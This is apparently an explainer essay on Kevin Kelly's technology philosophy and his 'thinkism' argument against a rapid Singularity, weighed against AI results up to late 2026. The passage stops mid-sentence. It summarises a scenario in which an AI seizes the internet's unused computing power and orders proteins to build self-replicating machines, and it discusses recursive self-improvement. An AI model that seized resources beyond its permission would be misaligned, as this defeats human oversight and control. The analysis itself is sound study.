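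The movement to cities is real evidence, because migrants can compare the two lives and many could go back. Kelly is less convincing when he adds that people's continued embrace of technology proves they have weighed it up and are better off. His concession to Kaczynski weakens this reply, because once a tool has become compulsory, people's use of it no longer shows that they prefer it.

### The Amish way

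Kelly's advice on living with the technium draws on the Amish, a Christian community known for horse-drawn buggies and for doing without mains electricity. He visited them several times, and in The Technium's *Amish Hackers* he calls them ingenious tinkerers. One of his photographs shows a home-built petrol-driven saw for cutting ice. Weiss (2013) also reported blenders that run on compressed air and refrigerators that run on gas.

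Kelly admires how the Amish decide which technologies to accept. A member who wants to try a new tool asks permission, and the others watch how it affects his family and neighbours. If they dislike the effects, he gives it up. *Amish Technology* (2009) quotes Kelly's conclusion that the Amish judge new things "by experience instead of by theory" and ban more than they adopt. One Amish man told Howard Rheingold that his people did not oppose progress but preferred it to come more slowly.

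Kelly tried something similar at home. Fortune's *Kevin Kelly's Apple II* (2010) describes him as living without a smartphone, a laptop or broadcast television. But Kelly made a private choice, whereas the Amish decide as a community and can require a member to give up a tool. Outside such a community, a person without a phone still has to deal with employers and banks that expect one. The Amish example therefore supports trying tools out, but it equally supports collective bans, which Kelly is doubtful about.

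### Testing in use

Kelly is skeptical of bans because people are bad at predicting how a technology will be used and what harm it will do. A year after he built the phonograph, Edison listed dictation, talking clocks and recording the last words of the dying among its uses, and added music almost as an afterthought. Early worries about cars concerned exploding engines and faulty brakes. Traffic jams, long commutes and polluted cities came only when there were many cars. Kelly therefore answered proposals like Bill Joy's by advising people to try new technologies early and correct them in use.

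He contrasts this policy with the precautionary principle, and attacks a strict version under which nobody may adopt a technology until its supporters have shown it to be safe. He is right that no technology could pass this test, and that the technology it would replace may be worse. But he presents the 1992 Rio Declaration as the principle's original form and leaves out the declaration's opening condition, which limits the principle to "threats of serious or irreversible damage". With that condition, the principle applies to the cases where trial and error works worst.

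Kelly's main example is the insecticide DDT. Spraying it inside houses in the 1950s cut malaria sharply. Farmers then put tons of it on cotton, which harmed birds and fish, and governments turned against it. A treaty signed in 2001 lets countries keep using DDT against insects that carry disease, though Kelly dates the treaty to 1991 and says it set out to end DDT use altogether. By 2023 he was citing DDT to Noahpinion as an example of regulation that worked, since governments had moved it from plantations to careful use in villages.

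Thalidomide, which Kelly mentions only in passing, is a harder case for his argument. Companies in Europe and elsewhere sold the drug for morning sickness from the late 1950s, and about 10,000 children were born with severe defects. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept asking for better evidence and never approved it, so few American children suffered. Testing in use did reveal the harm, but only through injuries to children.

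Kelly does see a place for government. In the Noahpinion interview, he says users steer a technology by choosing what to use, governments by regulating it, and inventors by fixing problems as they appear. He wants regulators to wait for evidence of harm, because early rules "tend to brake more than steer".

### Protopia

Kelly does not expect this process to lead to a perfect society. In *The Technium* (Kelly, 2014), an interview with the website Edge, he calls himself a "protopian". *Protopia* is his word for a future that improves slightly each year but also creates new problems. Haldar's *Technium* quotes a passage in which Kelly says that every new technology creates almost as many problems as it solves. He thinks the balance is still slightly positive, because even a troublesome technology adds the choice of whether to use it.

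Big Think gives Kelly's figure for yearly improvement as 1 per cent. Nobody would notice that in a single year, but at that rate the world would be twice as good after 70 years. The arithmetic is right, but there is no unit for how good the world is. Counting problems against solutions also treats them as about the same size. One disaster can outweigh many small conveniences, so protopia is best understood as a hope that the world will improve on average.

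### Who decides?

The most common objection to Kelly is that calling technology inevitable discourages people from making choices that are still open. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley, uses the term "technological defeatism" for the assumption that a technology is here to stay, which leads people to change their norms to fit it without asking whether they could change the technology.

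The New Atlantis made a similar complaint about an essay in *Wired* in which Kelly said that mass surveillance was coming whether or not anyone wanted it. He admitted that a state which watched people without being watched would be "hell", and recommended surveillance in both directions. The critic objected that Kelly had shifted responsibility from people to their tools, and had treated two-way surveillance as something a society could just choose. The watchers have good reasons to refuse it, and Kelly doesn't explain who would make them agree.

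Historians have argued that human choices shape technology, citing machines that lost to their competitors. In "How the Refrigerator Got Its Hum" (1985), Ruth Schwartz Cowan described the competition between gas and electric refrigerators in the 1920s and 1930s. The gas models worked, had few moving parts and made no noise. But General Electric and other large companies put far more money into developing and advertising electric ones, and General Electric also had an interest in selling equipment to power companies. The British historian David Edgerton argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that most inventions fail, and that histories which follow only the successes make technological development look more direct than it was.

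Kelly could answer Cowan that refrigeration was inevitable, while history and human will decided between gas and electricity. But this reasoning can explain any outcome, since he can call an invention that spreads part of the structure and dismiss one that fails as a detail or as too early. AT&T showed a picture phone in 1964, attracted about 500 subscribers and gave up. In 2010 Kelly took the picture phone's slow progress as evidence both that it was inevitable and that it was not. Video calls have since become ordinary, which supports his view, but the support would be stronger if he had said beforehand what would count against it.

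Kelly's claim that technologies "can be postponed but not stopped" is definite enough to check. He notes that nuclear power was still growing by 2 per cent a year although some countries had banned it. But several governments closed reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the world's nuclear plants produced barely more electricity in 2024 than in 2006. Countries have also almost entirely stopped making the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer, under a 1987 treaty. Kelly could call this a replacement rather than a ban, since engineers had substitutes, but the treaty made companies switch.

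Kelly admits that his sample is small. He told Noahpinion that there is "only one technium" and that he would like to compare a hundred civilisations on other planets. He has kept the idea nevertheless, and in PBS's *Writer Kevin Kelly*, broadcast in June 2025, he still presented technology as one vast ecosystem.

Kelly has changed his mind about how complex technology will become. In *What Technology Wants*, he described three possible futures for complexity and bet on the first, in which most technology stays simple because simple things work. In the third, which he thought a remote possibility, no one person would be able to understand the most complex things people use each day. When Cooperman emailed him in 2023 to ask whether he would still make that bet, Kelly replied, "These days I think we are moving towards #3."

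No single engineer understands a whole airliner, but a team can divide the work and trace a fault to a part that somebody designed. Faults are harder to trace in a trained neural network, because nobody set its connections by hand. Kelly's advice to try things and correct them depends on someone being able to find out what went wrong.

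## What is "thinkism", and does the argument go through?

Kelly's advice to try new technologies and correct them in use works only if they change slowly enough to correct. Some writers on AI expect a *Singularity*, a point at which smarter-than-human AI makes progress so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Kelly has argued against this idea since 2006, mainly by saying that even very fast thinking cannot replace experiments.

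### The scenarios

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form at a symposium in March 1993. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. A slightly different version of the talk appeared that winter in the *Whole Earth Review*, Kelly's old magazine.

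Vinge argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can imagine what would happen, while natural selection tests a design by building it and letting it live or die. He thought that machines running such imagined trials at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. He also drew on the *intelligence explosion* that the British mathematician I. J. Good had described in the 1960s. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, and that machine could design one better still. Vinge did not say how long this would take, but he asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after it began.

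*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts that AI will do everything a person can by 2029 and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it.

The most detailed scenario appeared in "Why Work Toward the Singularity", from the Singularity Institute, a Californian group that studied the risks and benefits of superhuman AI. LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* lists it among the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder. In it, an AI takes over all the unused computing power on the internet within hours. A few hours later it has solved protein folding for artificial proteins, so it can work out which chain of chemical units will fold into the shape it needs. It emails orders to a dozen laboratories and receives the proteins by courier two days later. Once mixed, they assemble themselves into a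 tiny sound-controlled device that can build more advanced machines.

### Kelly's argument in steps

Kelly replied in September 2008 with The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008). His argument has five steps:

1. Nothing in physics or in the human mind rules out a machine as smart as a person, and probably nothing rules out a smarter one. It could exist by 2045 or long before.
2. Nobody can find out how an unfamiliar thing works by thought alone. Scientists need data from experiments, and they do not yet have enough data to come close to preventing death.
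3. Many experiments run at the pace of whatever they test. Cells have a slow metabolism, and physicists who want to know more about subatomic particles have to build a collider first.
4. A computer can simulate a cell faster than the cell lives, but researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells.
5. Smarter-than-human AI will therefore speed up discovery without making it instant.

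Kelly finds thinkism in the institute's remark that even humans could probably overcome the remaining difficulties "given hundreds of years to think about it". He imagines people recognising a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says "not much" will happen the next day.

Kelly expects such an AI to emerge on the internet, probably from Google, and to ask questions no human would ask. He also hopes it will accelerate discovery significantly. Having conceded this much, he disagrees with his opponents mostly about how fast discovery will go.

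The second step is too broad. Mathematicians prove theorems without a laboratory, and programmers can test most programs on the computer where they write them. Kelly takes his examples from biology and physics, but Good's loop consists of AI designing AI, and the experiments for that run on computers. They still use a lot of computing power, and training a large model can take months, but their speed doesn't depend on living cells or particle colliders. Kelly's argument therefore applies more to what a smarter AI could do in medicine than to how quickly AI could become smarter.

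The institute's scenario also involves more than thought, since the AI orders proteins and waits two days for them. The scenario's doubtful assumption is that everything works the first time. Suppose the device needs twelve proteins, each with a 90 per cent chance of working. All twelve will work only 28 per cent of the time (0.9¹²). If the failures are bad luck, the AI can reorder the faulty proteins, and the chance of a full set rises to 89 per cent after a second delivery. But if the AI has misunderstood how the parts interact, it may need many rounds of experiments to find out why the device fails. The delay depends on how long each round takes, which may be two days for proteins and decades for experiments on human ageing.

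### How much time faster thinking can save

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part takes. If a ten-year research project involves eight years of thinking followed by two years of experiments, an AI that thinks 1,000 times faster would cut the eight years to about three days. The experiments would still take two years, so the whole project would go only about five times faster.

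If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. This never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* is. The table shows how much faster a project becomes when thinking speeds up 1,000 times, first with experiments at their original speed and then with experiments ten times faster.

| Share of time spent thinking | Experiments unchanged | Experiments ten times faster |
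|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 20 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 48 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 168 times |

The first column of results supports Kelly. Once thinking is very fast, making it faster saves almost no time, because nearly all the time that remains is spent waiting. To a mind running ten million times faster than a human one, a day's wait for a result would seem like 27,000 years.

The second column shows where his argument can be challenged. Amdahl's formula treats the amount of experimental work as fixed, which is reasonable for a mind that is only faster than a human one. Vinge called such a mind "weakly superhuman" and doubted that a thousand years of thought would give a dog any human insight. A mind that was better as well as faster might need fewer experiments or find quicker ways to do them.

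### Quicker and fewer experiments

Michael Anissimov, a futurist who had worked for the Singularity Institute, takes up this point in *Think Twice* (2013). He says an AI could run experiments faster, get more from each one, run many at once and choose the most useful.

Machines already run many experiments at once. Anissimov describes a machine that tests 1,536 chemical compounds together, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. This saves time only for experiments that do not depend on one another. Suppose a project needs 100 experiments that each last a month. Run one after another, they take more than eight years. If researchers can plan all the experiments in advance, they can run them together and finish in a month. If the work falls into ten rounds, each planned from the results of the last, it takes ten months. If every experiment depends on the one before, extra laboratories save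 no time. They also cannot shorten a single long experiment, such as a trial that follows patients for five years.

Shrinking an experiment can help too. Instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, Anissimov suggests dropping a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber. Fall time is proportional to the square root of the height, so a drop 100,000 times shorter takes about 1/316 as long. A biologist gains less from shrinking an experiment, because a cell does not divide any sooner in a smaller dish. She can still use fewer cells, if her sensors are good enough to collect as much information from ten as from a million.

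Simulation can save the most time where scientists already know the rules. Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand because they understand the forces and materials. Anissimov expects a superhuman AI to do the same for biology, first simulating molecules in detail and then finding simpler rules that predict how larger systems behave. He accepts that "real, physical experimentation will be needed" to check the models, which is Kelly's fourth step. He adds that once an experiment has confirmed part of a model, the AI can reuse that part at full speed. Kelly does not address this. Checking slows discovery most when a field is new and less as its models improve.

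Anissimov's historical evidence supports him less than he thinks. During the Second World War, governments produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and electronic computers within six years. He estimates that innovation went three or four times faster than before the war, and admits that the figure is subjective. The wartime record shows that people can do research much faster than usual when they spend enough on it, but a gain of three or four times is what we would expect if Kelly is right.

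He is also inconsistent about how much anyone can predict. He says a lesser intelligence cannot set firm limits on what a greater one will achieve, and suggests starting with a tentative probability of, say, 10 per cent for indefinitely long human lives. Yet he ends by saying that superhuman scientists will "predictably" outrun human calendar time.

### How much can a mind infer from little data?

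If Kelly underestimates what scientists could learn from existing data, a better thinker would need fewer new experiments. History provides some support for this, because people have sometimes been slow to use what they already had. Anissimov notes that ancient civilisations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first known flight with people aboard was in 1783. People had lenses for more than two thousand years before anyone used them to discover cells. The lenses also illustrate Kelly's point, because biologists could not have discovered cells by thinking harder about what they saw with the naked eye.

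Anissimov also cites a portrait of Napoleon only six pixels by seven, which half the people in one study recognised. He takes this as evidence that a mind with the right methods needs very little information. But those people had seen Napoleon's portrait before and only had to recognise it. An AI that has read the whole of biology would similarly need little new data to recognise something it already knew. The example doesn't show that the AI could work out an unknown cellular process from so little data, because nothing it had read would describe that process.

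Yudkowsky made a bolder claim in *That Alien Message*, published in May 2008, four months before Kelly's essay. He argued that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently, and that a large team of physicists and code-breakers could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of an alien picture. He wrote that a superhuman AI watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

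A computational physicist replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* that this is wrong, or at least misleading. Three frames give only three positions for the apple, and some constant acceleration will fit any three positions perfectly, so the observer needs a fourth frame even to test whether the acceleration is constant. Also, near the Earth's surface, Einstein's theory differs from Newton's by about one part in a billion, far less than a webcam could detect.

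Yudkowsky claims only that the AI would consider general relativity, not that it would prefer it to Newton's theory. Physicists needed other evidence to choose between the two, and some of it already existed. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and in 1915 Einstein explained the difference without a new experiment. But astronomers could test his prediction that the sun bends starlight only during an eclipse, and they did not get good photographs until 1919. A cleverer physicist might have found the theory decades earlier but would still have had to wait for an eclipse to test that prediction.

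### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle position in an October 2024 essay, also called "Machines of Loving Grace". He rejects an overnight transformation for much the same reasons as Kelly: cells and animals take time to respond, data is scarce, and some steps have to follow others. But he predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

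Amodei argues that much of biology's progress comes from a few methods that let researchers measure or change living things more easily, and that more talent would find such methods sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He also thinks that clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs have only small effects. Researchers generally need about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large.

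Progress would have to become about ten times faster to meet Amodei's forecast. If biologists now spend half their time on experiments, AI would have to get those done about five times faster and almost eliminate the time spent thinking. This seems possible for laboratory work that robots can do in parallel, but harder for trials that follow people for years. Amodei's company sells the kind of system he describes, which is a reason to examine his figures carefully, but he accepts every step of Kelly's argument and still predicts an upheaval within a decade.

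### Is the Singularity always near?

Kelly had made a different argument two years before he wrote about thinkism. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he says that the Singularity is an illusion created by the shape of an exponential curve. If something doubles every ten years, a chart of its history looks flat for a long time and then shoots upwards at the end. The steep part always appears at the year the chart ends, whether that is 1800 or 2100.

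As evidence, Kelly reproduced the blogger Kevin Drum's extension of a Kurzweil chart that plots major events in the history of life and technology. The extended chart reaches the Singularity now. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called the extension "utterly invalid". The chart counts years backwards from the present on a logarithmic scale, where each step is ten times closer to today, so its line can only run towards today. Kurzweil is right about the chart, but Kelly's argument doesn't depend on it, because Kurzweil agrees that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere.

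Kurzweil's better reply is that a smooth curve can still pass a level that matters. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 20 million and changed ordinary life, although the curve had the same shape. Similarly, water heated at a steady rate boils at a definite temperature, although the temperature graph shows no bend beforehand.

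Exponential growth is also not the only possibility. In exponential growth, a quantity *x* increases at a rate proportional to its size, or d*x*/d*t* = *kx*. Each doubling takes the same time, and *x* never becomes infinite. Suppose instead that a smarter AI both improves itself by larger steps and takes those steps more often. The rate might then depend on the square of its ability, so that d*x*/d*t* = *kx*². If *x* starts at *x*₀, the solution is:

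*x* = *x*₀/(1 − *kx*₀*t*)

This reaches infinity at the finite time 1/(*kx*₀), because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 10 years, the second takes 5 and the third 2.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. A singularity of this kind does not recede as people approach it, since it is 10 years away after 10 years and 5 years away after 15.

Nothing physical can become infinite. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an estimate, based on the physics of an ideal computer, that computing power cannot go on doubling every 18 months beyond 2250. But that limit is too distant to prevent an enormous change first. The experiments Kelly says are needed would impose a limit much sooner. If each doubling required at least a year of tests, the doublings in the example would stop getting shorter after the fourth, in the nineteenth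 year. From then on, growth would be exponential again, so *x* would not become infinite, but it would still increase about a thousandfold in the next ten years.

Nobody knows which equation fits AI, or whether one measure of ability can capture it. Kelly doubts that the loop has to start. A chimpanzee is much cleverer than an ant but cannot make a mind cleverer than its own, and he says people only assume that they can make one cleverer than theirs. Kurzweil replies that chimpanzees lack the means to build technology, while people have begun to model parts of the brain. Engineers may not need to understand a smarter mind to make one, since they already train networks whose abilities they cannot fully explain.

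### Would anyone notice?

Kelly also thinks that people living through a singularity would not recognise it. The Technium illustrates this with a joke in which a caveman sitting round a fire with others announces that they are talking. The others ask what he means and whether he has finished with that bone. Kelly repeated the idea on a podcast with Nils Gilman in September 2026. According to Gilman, Kelly considers language a singularity, visible only in retrospect, and thinks the AI version will always be "about to happen".

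The example of language shows that a great change can go unnoticed when it is slow, but people can notice a fast one, as they did within hours of the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. If Kelly is right that nobody will recognise the change until afterwards, that is a reason to watch for it more carefully, because people cannot correct a change they have not noticed.

Kelly told Gilman that there is some truth in the phrase "the rapture of the nerds", which likens the Singularity to the ascent of the faithful into heaven in some Christian beliefs. He found it "kind of silly" to expect AI to bring either immortality or extinction, with nothing in between. That objection is reasonable, because most technologies have had mixed effects. But the Singularity's resemblance to a religious belief is not evidence about machines. That same week an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about self-improving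 AI, and judging that warning requires looking at what the systems can do.

### The Maes-Garreau effect

Kelly also distrusts the forecasts because the forecasters may hope that AI will save them from death. He reports in The Technium that Kurzweil was taking 250 pills a day to live until 2045, when superhuman AI might cure ageing and keep him alive indefinitely.

Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, noticed that several colleagues expected to copy their minds into computers. For a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she compared the dates they and others had predicted with the years they would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the roboticist, the dates matched for all of them. Maes did not keep the data, so in 2007 Kelly collected predictions of the Singularity himself. He reports in *The Maes-Garreau Point* that half of them fell within the predictor's lifetime,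 if everyone lived to 100. He nevertheless proposed a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that *most* favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested whether people predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 (22 per cent) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. The range of 16 to 25 years accounted for 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* found almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and how many years away they placed human-level AI. If people chose dates near the end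 of their lives, younger forecasters would have placed it much further away.

These results count against the pattern Maes saw, but they do not quite test Kelly's law. A 30-year-old who expects AI in 20 years satisfies the law without placing the date near her death. Because the law is so easy to satisfy, a forecast that fits it is poor evidence of wishful thinking. AI Impacts also notes that the effect may still exist for mind-copying or the Singularity, since those could save the forecaster's life more directly than human-level AI could. Even then, a forecaster's hopes may explain why he makes a forecast without showing that it is wrong.

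### Not overnight, or not in your lifetime?

Kelly opens *Thinkism* by promising to explain "why you don't have to worry about the Singularity in your lifetime". His argument supports only the much weaker conclusion that it will not happen overnight. He does not estimate how much faster discovery will go, and without an estimate he cannot say what will happen within a lifetime.

A reader who was 30 when the essay appeared would be 67 in 2045. If smarter-than-human AI arrived then and made research five times faster, she would see a century's worth of progress at the old pace by the time she was 87. Even if research only doubled in speed, she would see 40 years' worth. To justify "not in your lifetime", Kelly would need to add that AI will come much later than 2045, which he says is not certain, or that the experiments will take many decades even with an AI's help.

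Kelly comes closest to showing this for immortality, which he says will require "many generations of experiments on living organisms". Researchers might find early signs that a treatment slows ageing, but they can show conclusively that it lets people live to 150 only by waiting. Few other technologies need such a long test. An AI could change how people work or fight long before it had solved every problem in biology, so his reassurance that readers "can relax" does not follow.

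The end of the essay also undercuts its opening. Kelly predicts that people will realise the Singularity has "already happened", with different benefits from the ones they expected. If smarter-than-human AI could arrive long before 2045, as he allows, many of his readers might live through that Singularity after all.

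## How has the thinkism argument fared against AI results?

If Kelly is right that experiments set the pace of discovery, AI should have helped most in the fields that depend least on experiments. By December 2026, results were available to compare from mathematics, which needs no experiments, from medicine, where researchers have to wait for human bodies to respond, and from several fields in between.

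### Mathematics

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's proof, the speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid, a case that Clay's rules allow.

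OpenAI set the model to work on all six open prize problems on 1 September, without expecting it to solve any, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). By the company's figures, the effort grew from about 100 AI agents to as many as 10,000 and produced a proof after 88 hours. That is at most 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of nonstop work for one agent. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate that the same run would have cost a customer about $22 million. Kelly had mocked the idea of solving problems with centuries of thought, but something close to that worked in this case.

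A second model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before. The check covers only the statement typed into Lean, so people still have to confirm that it is the right one. By 20 September nobody outside OpenAI had announced a full check of the code. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried".

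The Lean code also does not show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that their arguments differ. In one step, the paper controls a solution using four extra derivatives of the input, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. In another, both the bound and the reasoning behind it differ. They accept that the code proves the theorem, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. A mathematician who wants to learn from the paper has to check it separately.

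On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 it had given the model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and that the mathematicians who advised on the release have not endorsed the findings. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts a day later because a sign error in one also invalidated the other two. OpenAI revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

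About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain serious errors. Nobody can say how many of the 372 problems OpenAI has solved until other mathematicians have checked the results without Lean proofs.

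Checking a proof can take much longer than finding it. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This is half of another prize problem. The model had a written proof on 9 September, but the Lean version took until 16 October, according to company dates quoted in Peter Woit's blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. Five physicists whom OpenAI had chosen accepted the result on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had still not released, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

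Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had made with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. Clay's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for two years.

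Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also claimed on 20 November that a fluid's speed can become infinite with no outside force. They had not yet released a data file the proof depends on, so others could not fully check it.

Kelly wrote that without experiments an intelligence "can have thoughts but not results", but this limit doesn't apply to mathematics, where a proof is a result. People still need time to understand the proofs. Alpöge warned that his own summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. This difficulty is a loss to mathematicians, who had hoped to learn why the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it isn't the delay that Kelly described.

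### AI research

People who build AI systems run their experiments on computers, so they are limited by computing power rather than by how fast cells grow. Anthropic's figures suggest that AI does a growing share of this work. Telling the Future repeats the company's claim that its models wrote 80 per cent of its new code in May 2026. In September Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic reported both figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings behind the second.

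Neither figure measures speed. If people wrote as much code as before, a share of 80 per cent would mean five times as much code in total, but somebody would have to test it and much of it might not matter. If Claude did 26 per cent of the research instantly, and that part had taken 26 per cent of the hours, the research as a whole would go only about 1.35 times faster. This fits another Anthropic finding, that AI had not produced a sustained twofold acceleration in the company's progress.

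Human review seems to be one of the slow steps. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 458*, says when he returned from leave in February 2026, some of his colleagues had stopped writing code and were managing Claude's work instead. He describes people moving into a "verification layer" above the AI systems, and says that often "it is the humans that are slowing them down". He predicts AI systems will be able to design their own successors by December 2028. A company can shorten human review, at some risk, by trusting its AI more, but that does not shorten a training run.

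In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that a 10-point improvement in AI helps researchers find another 8 points, which help them find another 6.4. The gains would shrink each round and total about 50 points, unless someone paid for more people or chips. If the first 10 points instead led to 12, and those to 14.4, the gains would keep growing without extra spending. On this judgement, AI is speeding up AI research, but Good's intelligence explosion has not begun.

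The main dispute is over whether limited computing power would slow such a loop. AI researchers usually have more ideas than they can test, and some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. A laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers and the same number of chips would therefore have long queues for experiments. The other side replies, much as Anissimov did about science in general, that better researchers would need fewer and smaller experiments, and would find more efficient algorithms that let the same chips run more of them.

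Economists describe this dispute using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits how much extra thinking can speed up research. Suppose thinking and computing matter equally at the start. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited thinking makes research only twice as fast, but with an elasticity of 0.83 the limit is about 32 times as fast. A fairly small difference in elasticity can therefore determine whether Kelly's limit is severe or hardly noticeable.

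In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily researchers can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their first model, researchers could replace it easily. In their second, which accounted for the rising cost of experiments on the largest AI models, researchers could hardly replace it at all. Four companies and ten years are too little data to show which model is right. The companies also had no workforce of AI systems doing research, which might behave differently from a human one.

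Kelly's limit does seem to apply to AI research, since Anthropic has a great deal of artificial labour but has not doubled its rate of progress. Nobody knows how much the limit slows the work. A laboratory could show that Kelly was wrong about this field by making progress several times faster for a year or more without adding chips.

### Protein structure

In the scenario Kelly mocked in 2008, an AI solves protein folding for artificial proteins within hours. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

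In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ten-millionth of a millimetre, which is less than the width of an atom. The next best method's error was nearly three times as large. AlphaFold could often predict a shape in minutes. By July 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

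AlphaFold's speed supports Kelly's opponents. Kelly wrote that no intelligence could work out how the body functions by reading everything scientists had published and "then contemplating it". AlphaFold did something like this for one part of the problem by finding patterns in existing data that biologists had failed to find in decades of trying.

AlphaFold's dependence on laboratory data supports Kelly's argument. DeepMind trained the program on about 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured over half a century. AlphaFold also compares a protein with its relatives in other species, because amino acids that tend to change together are often in contact. Those comparisons depend on years of gene sequencing, and the program does less well on proteins with few known relatives.

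The institute's scenario was about artificial proteins, which an AI has to invent. In 2023 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported that about 19 per cent of the proteins it had designed with a program called RFdiffusion stuck to their targets in laboratory tests. This success rate was far higher than that of earlier methods, and a laboratory can test a hundred designs at once. But most designs still failed, so nobody could have mixed the first delivery of proteins and expected them all to work.

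For proteins, Kelly's limit applied mainly while scientists were collecting the data. After that, prediction was nearly instant. A program that predicted shapes as well as AlphaFold from the laws of physics alone, without training on measured shapes, would be strong evidence against his argument.

### The disputed enzymes

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its scientists gave the AI agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and told them to look for interesting new ones in gene databases. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, selected 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic says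 such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

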